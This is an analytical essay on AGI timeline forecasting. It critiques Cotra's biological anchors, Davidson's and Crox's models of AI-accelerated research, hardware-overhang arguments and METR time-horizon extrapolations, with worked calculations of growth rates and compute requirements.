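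Neither argument settles how fast the requirement for AGI is falling, because researchers can measure a fall only for something that a model has already done. Cotra treated breakthroughs, which make an impossible training run feasible, separately from steady improvement. Epoch AI makes an explicit guess. Its interactive model takes a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5×) from computer vision and multiplies it by an adjustable factor for how well it transfers to transformative AI.

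### Checking Cotra's forecast

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He takes these figures from John Crox (2025), whose *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander thinks the main error was the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

The recent figure matches Crox's text, which reports that spending grew about 2.5-fold a year, hardware became 35% to 60% more cost-effective and algorithms improved threefold, for a combined 10- to 12-fold a year. Alexander's forecast figure of 3.6× does not match, because Crox gives 2.5× for Davidson's original model. Davidson's settings support the lower number, since physical compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and software about 1.23-fold, which makes 2.3×, and population growth and slow hardware improvements add a little. Alexander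 also gives 3.6× as the recent growth of physical compute alone, so he may have used the number twice by mistake.

The correction changes the share of the error attributed to algorithms. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3× to 3× a year multiplies total growth by 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about three-quarters of the error using Alexander's figures and about half using Crox's. In Crox's figures, the rest comes from physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year instead of 1.9-fold.

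Alexander describes the gap in 2020 as twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 12/log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years at 3.6× a year, and 12/log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years at 10.7×. At the slower rate, an error of 5.5 orders of magnitude in the requirement would change the wait by as much as this 9.9-year difference. With Crox's rates of 2.5× and 12×, the waits are 30 and 11 years, and the equivalent error is 7.6 orders of magnitude.

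Adding 21.6 years to 2020 gives about 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra's median of 2052. The main reason for the gap is that she expected long-run growth to be slower than 3.6× a year. Her expected rates from 2025 for spending, hardware prices and algorithms combine to give 2.1- to 2.5-fold growth a year, and at that pace twelve orders of magnitude take 31 to 37 years. Her model also has spending grow faster before 2025, has progress in hardware and algorithms slow later, and takes a median over many possible requirements, so no single division reproduces her median exactly.

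### How much the anchors mattered

Alexander concludes that the choice of anchor made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing all but the most plausible one barely changes Cotra's estimate. He adds that the differences between horizon lengths are small compared with the effect of an error in estimating algorithmic progress, because that progress has an exponential effect.

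The first point is correct, but it only shows that the middle anchor lies between the others. A forecaster who chose a different anchor would get a very different date. The table shows how long after 2020 it would take to reach each of Cotra's main medians, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and assuming steady growth.

| Anchor | Gap in 2020 (orders of magnitude) | Wait at 2.5× a year | Wait at 3.6× | Wait at 10.7× |
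|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 4.5 | 11 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Short horizon | 7.5 | 19 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| Medium horizon | 11 | 28 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| Long horizon | 14.5 | 36 years | 26 years | 14 years |
| Evolution | 17.5 | 44 years | 31 years | 17 years |

With the medium horizon, correcting growth from 3.6× to 10.7× a year brings the forecast date forward by about nine years. Choosing the short horizon instead of the long one brings it forward by nearly thirteen years at 3.6× growth, and by seven at 10.7×. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, but an error in the requirement can also move the date by years because it can be as large as seven orders of magnitude.

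Crox's own results also contradict Alexander's conclusion. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. Crox changed the growth rates and the hardware requirement separately, then together.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Requirement lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
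| Both | Late 2028 |

Lowering the hardware requirement moved the forecast date for AGI more than correcting the growth rates did. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, but using those numbers without lowering the requirement gave late 2034. Crox's average of 2030 also depends on the lower requirement.

That requirement is much less certain than the growth data. Crox estimates that the best systems of 2024 used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1% automation, so going from 2.5% to full automation takes a little over five. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to justify from data. In a conservative version, 2024's systems automate 1% of tasks and full automation takes eight orders of magnitude more effective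 compute, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion among forecasters. This is weak support for the model, because those forecasters follow the same trends and have read the same reports. Many combinations of errors would also give the same date. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 11.7 years at 10.7× a year, and a gap of 6.5 closes in the same time at 3.6×. Later measurements show that the growth rates were wrong, but the corrected forecast's agreement with current opinion does not show that the requirement was right.

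Training runs have so far been large enough to test only the lowest anchors. Epoch AI's rate implies 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for today's largest runs, well above the lifetime median of 10²⁸, and nobody has built AGI. If growth continues at 10.7× a year, developers would pass the short-horizon median of 10³¹ in about six months and the medium-horizon median about three and a half years later.

### Davidson's model of AI doing AI research

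In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a set pace. In Davidson's model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the pace depends on how much work goes into research, including work by AI systems, so AI helps to lower the hardware requirement for better AI.

Davidson's model measures how useful AI is before it reaches human level by the share of cognitive tasks it can "readily" perform, weighted by their economic value. "Readily" means using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His best guess is that training a system able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to perform 20% of them. If the requirement for all tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP, AI would reach 20% at 10³² FLOP.

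He estimates the size of this gap from several comparisons. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20% of human jobs even with training. Training a model three times larger on three times more data takes only about ten times more compute, so the gap could be small. It could also be very large, because computers are much better at some tasks than others. AI might automate 20% of all work through memory, speed and constant attention long before it could do the rest.

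Larger training runs and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. Companies also invest more as AI becomes more valuable. This automation and investment both increase research, which improves hardware and algorithms and so makes the next systems more capable.

The speed-up is small at first. If AI does 20% of the research tasks and people spend the time they save on the other 80%, research goes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, and at 40% it goes 1.67 times as fast. Davidson's estimates are slightly higher, at 1.3 and 1.8. In his simulations, automation shortens the period between 20% and 100% by a factor of about 2.5, and its median length is three years.

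Alexander reports that Davidson's model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Alexander attributes the change to AI improving itself, but Davidson also added faster growth in investment. Davidson expects a further gain from using the many chips available by the 2030s to get more out of each model, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. He thinks this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years if the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP.

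In a comment on Davidson's post, Kokotajlo ran the same model with a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gap of 100 instead of 10,000, and higher returns to software research. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. The dates from even a detailed model of feedback therefore depend heavily on the assumed requirement. If algorithms have improved at the rate Epoch AI estimates, effective compute has since passed 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP without producing AGI, so Kokotajlo's figure now looks too low.

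### How feedback affects the delay from a high requirement

Suppose AGI requires eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than we have now, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and AI starts to speed up research when four orders remain. Without this feedback, the wait is 16 years. If the feedback makes growth 2.5 times faster over the last four orders, the wait is 4/0.5 + 4/1.25 = 11.2 years.

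If the hardware requirement is 100 times higher, AGI will take longer to arrive. AI that helps with research can shorten this delay, but how much depends on whether that AI also becomes harder to build.

| Case | Wait without feedback | Wait with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 16 years | 11.2 years |
| Two orders higher, useful AI equally harder to build | 20 years | 15.2 years |
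| Two orders higher, useful AI no harder to build | 20 years | 12.8 years |

If useful AI also needs two more orders of magnitude, the higher requirement still causes a four-year delay. If AI becomes useful at the same point as before, it helps developers cross the extra two orders, and the delay is only 1.6 years. AI can contribute more the longer it is useful before reaching human level, which is why Davidson finds that, for a fixed requirement, AGI comes sooner when the distance between 20% and full automation is larger.

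A constant speed-up is a simplification, because more capable AI should speed up research more. If the first order of magnitude takes a year and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before, four orders of magnitude take 2.4 years and eight take 2.9. Doubling the number needed therefore adds only about six months, and any requirement would be reached within three years unless something stops the acceleration.

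Whether progress can accelerate like this depends on how quickly research gets harder. If AI systems do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A, then in the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time if the ratio λ/β is above one and falls if the ratio is below one. Davidson's model uses a ratio of 1.25, meaning that doubling the research input doubles efficiency 1.25 times. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95. Progress would accelerate with Davidson's value and slow down with the lower one, although the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

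Feedback also matters less if the requirement is low. In Crox's central version, ordinary growth would bring effective compute to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2029, which Crox considers enough for nearly full automation. Crox estimates that feedback brings AGI forward by only one to two years in this version, because AI contributes little to research until about a year before AGI.

### Signs of feedback by 2026

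In 2026 Alexander judged that AI self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. That agrees with Crox's forecast, in which AI can automate more than 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027, while the overall pace of progress hardly changes. Progress speeds up sharply only in 2028, when AI automates more than 80%. The fact that progress hasn't visibly accelerated so far is therefore little evidence against strong feedback later.

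A small speed-up would be hard to detect. If research went 1.3 times as fast, algorithmic progress would rise from 3× to about 4.2× a year, which is well within the range of current estimates. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability scale could detect an acceleration. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations where the rate hadn't changed.

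In the real data, researchers found that capability growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, several months before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They credit these models with much of the faster progress that followed. People can evidently double the pace with one good idea, so a future acceleration would not by itself show that AI caused it.

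The share of tasks that AI performs does not directly measure feedback either, because researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Crox suggests that modeling how much AI speeds up research may be better. A laboratory could estimate this speedup by comparing how long similar projects take with and without AI.

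## Whether compute is the right quantity for a threshold

Forecasts based on a hardware requirement also depend on premise 4, that AGI follows soon after developers have enough compute. If developers mainly lack ideas, computers could get faster for decades without AGI being developed. Researchers were already arguing about this in the 1970s, and computers have since passed several of the speeds that forecasters thought might be enough.

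### McCarthy and Moravec

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". AI researchers' computers in the 1970s performed about a million operations a second. Moravec thought matching the brain took 10¹⁴, so the two men disagreed about the requirement by a factor of 100 million. McCarthy added that most AI researchers believed they needed fundamentally new ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

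McCarthy saw heavy computation as a sign of ignorance. A person playing chess or Go divides the position into parts, studies them separately and then considers how they interact. Chess programs lacked this skill, and Deep Blue compensated by doing many millions of times as much computation. McCarthy expected that once researchers understood the skill, they would write programs that played at human level with far less computation.

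In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec argued that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. Most intuitive skill is unconscious, and he thought it required trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He had some evidence from his own field, robotics, where researchers' computers became about a hundred times faster in the first half of the 1990s and their robots began to drive long distances at speed.

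Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The typical machine hardly mattered if the pace depended on the largest computer available to any researcher. In 1998 the largest supercomputers performed a few million MIPS, tens of thousands of times more than a personal computer, which performed a few hundred at most. Forecasts based on the largest training run assume that the largest computer determines the pace.

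Later events support Moravec more than McCarthy. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by learning from games, without anyone first working out how people divide up a position. Shulman, who discusses the case with Yudkowsky in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), had bet on AlphaGo, largely because DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software.

Neural networks improved because of better ideas as well as more data and compute. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave four reasons why the networks had worked badly for so long: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen both poor starting values for the parameters and the wrong operation for the artificial neurons.

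In chess, hardware contributed more than software to reaching an old standard of play cheaply, but reaching a new standard also required new software. Hippke's measurements of chess programs imply that a program from about twenty years later could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Twenty years of better hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. But faster computers could not have brought the 1995 program anywhere near the later one's strength.

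### Thresholds that computers have passed

If hardware were nearly all that mattered, AGI should have appeared soon after computers matched the brain's speed at a reasonable price. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. She found that computing cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour for each FLOP/s, so matching Moravec's estimate would cost about $3 an hour. If his figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

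She did the same for other estimates and worked out when the computing power in each would cost $100 an hour, roughly what an expensive worker costs. The last column below adds the number of brains that the data centre Colossus 2 could run under each estimate at its full speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year it costs $100 an hour | Brains Colossus 2 could run |
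|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 | 50 million |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | 150,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 | 1,500 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 | 0.15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell metabolism | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 | 0.00015 |

Grace's later dates are probably too early, because she assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years. Epoch AI measured a slower rate for 2006 to 2021, at which a tenfold fall takes 8.3 years. At that rate, her last three dates become 2040, 2073 and 2098.

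Moravec expected suitable computers only in the 2020s, because his forecast was for a $1,000 machine. Grace found this puzzling, since a $1,000 "brain" that works forty hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than its work could earn. She thought somebody would build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

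Supercomputers have since passed most of the other estimates. Fugaku had exceeded Bostrom's high figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 2020. Colossus 2 exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than that. A data centre runs well below its full speed, and moving data between chips may slow it further, but these losses are small compared with the factor of 15,000 between Colossus 2 and Bostrom's high figure.

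Grace explained in advance that if people were sure computers had uneventfully passed the brain's level, they could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important and start to doubt that it is even fairly important. They might also expect AGI later. Ruling out the first view now seems justified for running compute. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, in 2005, so if AGI is still to arrive "soon after" that point, "soon" would have to mean more than twenty years.

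### What a missed date can mean

Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* concluded that engineers could close a million-fold gap between computers and brains in ten years. It described a system that might achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The forecast failed, but its failure did not test premise 4, because no AI laboratory obtained such a computer in the 1980s.

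When the hardware arrived on time but AGI did not, a forecaster can explain the absence in several ways. The estimated requirement may have been too low, perhaps because neurons do more than the estimate assumed. The forecast may have been wrong to count the compute needed to run an AGI, since a computer fast enough to run one may be far too slow to train one. Or the software may have been missing in McCarthy's sense, so that no affordable amount of compute would have helped with the methods of the time.

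A missed date does little to show whether the hardware estimate was too low or the software was missing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years of computers reaching a certain speed, a 20% chance that this speed is too low, and a 30% chance that the software will be missing. If ten years pass without AGI, the chance that the speed was too low rises to 40% and the chance that the software was missing rises to 60%. The ratio between them stays at two to three because AGI would have failed to arrive in either case. Someone who already thought hardware was the obstacle can therefore raise their estimate of the requirement, and someone who already agreed with McCarthy can claim to have been right.

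Forecasters can always choose a higher requirement, because published estimates for the brain go up to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Moravec's figure rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the mid-1990s. Forecasters then switched from the compute needed to run an AGI to the compute needed to train one, which raised the requirement much further. Both changes had good reasons, but if forecasters raise the requirement every time computers reach it, no observation can prove them wrong.

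Yudkowsky similarly complained in his debate with Shulman that people kept Moore's law looking steady by changing what they put on the graph's axes, even though home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020. He suspected that forecasters would do the same with AI. They might count parameters, then switch to training operations when a model with many parameters disappointed, and then correct that count for numerical precision or for the speed of connections between chips. He granted that someone could work out these corrections in advance.

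To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to name a maximum requirement and a waiting time before the hardware arrives. Sandberg calculated an energy limit that allows the brain at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second, which suggests a maximum for the compute needed to run an AGI. That is 13 times the speed of Colossus 2. If the capacity of the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven to eleven months, it will pass that level between late 2028 and early 2030. After that, anyone who accepts the limit will find it very hard to argue that computers are still too slow to run an AGI.

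A claim about training compute takes longer to test. Today's largest runs are ten and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure for evolution. If effective compute keeps growing by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, developers will reach that figure around 2035. If growth falls to 0.3 orders a year after four years, they will reach it around 2050. People could still disagree about whether developers had reached it, because estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain.

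People can test an AGI forecast before its final date if the forecaster also says what smaller amounts of compute should achieve. Davidson's model includes a prediction of how much compute AI needs to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, which people can check years earlier.

### When ideas arrive after the hardware

The delay between hardware and software also affects what happens once AGI exists. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) start from a version of the hardware argument that quantifies premise 4. In that version, computers more powerful than the brain become cheap within several decades, the software follows within about two decades, and human-level AI therefore arrives before 2060. They then ask what would happen if the software took longer.

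Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why more computing power might not be enough to make machines much more intelligent. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Some research has to happen in sequence, because an experimenter can't choose the next experiment before seeing the last result. 10,000 people working for one year probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. If AI research is like this, progress depends on rare insights, which faster computers may hardly speed up.

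If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If an insight is the last thing missing, computers will have continued to improve while researchers looked for it. Developers can then run many copies at once, or a much larger or faster version, as soon as they have the software. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang".

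The overhang grows with the delay between the hardware being ready and the software arriving. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a budget that pays for one copy when the hardware is first ready pays for 16 copies ten years later and 1,024 after 25 years. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for AI that arrives late but changes things smoothly. The later someone expects the software, the more abrupt a change they should expect.

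An abrupt change would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and the first developer would have a strong incentive to compromise on safety. Sandberg suggests building institutions beforehand to limit an arms race. But he expects little interest in guarding against a breakthrough that few people believe in after decades of disappointment.

Machine learning weakens the first half of the argument, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Suppose AGI needs a training run of 10³¹ FLOP, Cotra's median for short horizons. A computer that finishes this run in three and a half months must perform about 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If the trained system uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, as in Cotra's model, the same computer can run about 100 million copies at human speed. An AGI developed early would therefore also come with a large overhang, although the overhang would probably be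 larger if AGI came later.

How much those copies would speed up further progress is a separate dispute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress through software alone. Its companion piece, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, says the best objection is that research also needs compute. A hundred million AI researchers would have to split their chips between running themselves and running experiments.

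### How much depends on Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast follows mostly from its assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computers keep getting cheaper indefinitely, they will eventually be able to train AGI even by a method as inefficient as simulating the whole evolution of animals. Her anchors would then add little to the conclusion.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption won't have mattered much. This second point is itself a forecast, so it can't yet count as evidence.

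Nostalgebraist's figures from Cotra's model show how much the forecast depends on the assumed improvement in hardware. With Cotra's full improvement, a factor of several million, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. With an improvement of about 860-fold it is 52%, and with none it is 34%. Each tenfold improvement adds about six percentage points, as one would expect if the requirement could lie almost anywhere in a very wide range. The hardware assumption therefore only partly determines the forecast, but the model's conclusion that transformative AI is more likely than not this century depends on it.

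The objection has less force for the next few years, because better performance per dollar supplies only about a seventh of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. A forecast for the 2040s depends much more on performance per dollar, because budgets will probably have levelled off by then.

Alexander agrees with Nostalgebraist's more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. He thinks the important guess was about algorithmic progress. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, says that the hard part was the compute requirement and that Kokotajlo improved on Cotra's model mainly by replacing her anchors with his own estimate.

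The reply also explains when multiplying rough guesses works. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the product is unreliable however careful the other four are. A guess at the compute requirement could have this problem, since for some methods no amount of compute may be enough.

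### Whether present methods are enough

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects much more from the present course of AI development. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance at roughly 60% that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

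If LeCun is right, no amount of compute will turn language models into AGI, and a forecast based on a compute requirement can only be right by accident. A forecaster who is unsure can include that possibility in the estimate. Suppose the compute forecast gives a 40% chance of AGI within four years, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that present methods can't reach AGI at any scale. The chance falls to 28% (70% of 40%), plus the chance that someone finds a better method in time. If the better method comes much later, enormous data centres will already be available to run it, which is Shulman and Sandberg's abrupt case.

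The best evidence for present methods is that measured performance has improved predictably as developers added compute. Shulman pointed out in 2021 that scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, so he was confident they would hold for the next couple, but not for ten more. Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky had said that a model's measured performance could improve as predicted without the model seeming much smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep matching the measurements, and GPT-4 proved much more capable than GPT-3.

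Shulman said that a sharp bend in the graphs of error on programming or mathematics problems would show that Yudkowsky was right, if it came from a single discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer and not from larger inputs. Alexander finds only two bends in the history of AI so far. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which use extra computation on each problem (test-time compute).

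Alexander considers the second bend too small to count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that it does count, because it changed how ability grows with compute. The paper cites an estimate that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the one before. By METR's measurements, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, so a 2.5-fold increase in training compute accompanied a 61-fold increase in time horizon.

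A commenter on the reply doubts that this can continue, because having models work longer on each problem soon costs more than hiring a person. In the commenter's view, test-time compute gave AI a one-time gain of about two years of progress at very little cost. The case is unclear by Shulman's standard, because a new idea made the gain possible but the models also used more computation on each task.

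A single number for training compute is no longer enough to define the hardware requirement for AGI, because a model that works on a problem for an hour may match a much larger one that answers at once. A forecaster has to specify how much compute the system may use on each task as well as in training, and allowing more of one may reduce the need for the other.

### Whether there is a threshold at all

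If ability rises smoothly with compute, the amount needed for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. In Davidson's model, four orders of magnitude separate a system that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks from one that can perform all of them. If the share rose evenly, each order would add 20 percentage points, and requiring 100% instead of 90% would raise the requirement by half an order. At recent growth rates, that increase would take only about five months, so the exact definition would hardly matter. It would matter much more if the last few tasks were unusually difficult.

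Smooth progress can still lead to a sudden change in what AI is useful for. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 13% of such jobs. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. The error rate on each step may fall steadily for years, while the system goes from nearly useless to reliable in a small part of that time. Shulman likewise expects AI's economic impact to grow faster than its abilities, partly because better AI can help manage its own introduction.

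A threshold based on usefulness is easier to defend than one based on compute, because people can test whether a system completes a given job. Some forecasters therefore now ask how long a task an AI must be able to complete, rather than how much compute AGI needs.

### From required compute to required task length

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes at 50% reliability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models' time horizons precisely.

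METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. The choice of period matters far more. In METR's January data, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% reliability. Anthropic also puts the doubling time at about four months.

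The forecaster calculates a date with the same formula as before, replacing the compute requirement with a required task length. The waits below start from a task length of 16 hours in spring 2026 and assume a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
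| One working year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |

Nobody knows the required length either. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project guessed that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin serious self-improvement. He warns that the figure on METR's graph could be quite different, because METR's tasks don't translate perfectly into real work. Most of them involve software, with clear instructions and a result that METR can score. Real projects often lack both, so a system may need a measured horizon of years to do work that takes a person weeks.

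The AI Futures Project has set the required horizon for its Automated Coder at three years and, later, at one year. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 3), which moves the date about six months earlier at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median date moved by more than that, but he had also changed other parts of his forecast. Changing the doubling time can easily have a larger effect. With a required horizon of one year, shortening the doubling time from 196 days to four months moves the date about 17 months earlier.

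The forecast also depends on how reliable the model must be. If a model's chance of failing is the same in every hour of work, its horizon at 80% reliability is about a third of its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% is about a seventieth. Requiring 99% instead of 50% therefore adds about six doublings, or two years at four months each. That is about four times the time saved by cutting the required horizon from three years to one.

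A required task length has one clear advantage over a required amount of compute, which is that its plausible values run only from weeks to years, about two orders of magnitude, whereas Cotra's anchors cover thirteen. Forecasts would still depend on hardware, because a slowdown in compute growth would probably slow the growth of time horizons too, as Whitfill and colleagues argue. By their estimate of how horizons respond to compute, tripling the required length raises the effective compute needed about elevenfold, so the range from weeks to years corresponds to more than four orders of magnitude of effective compute.
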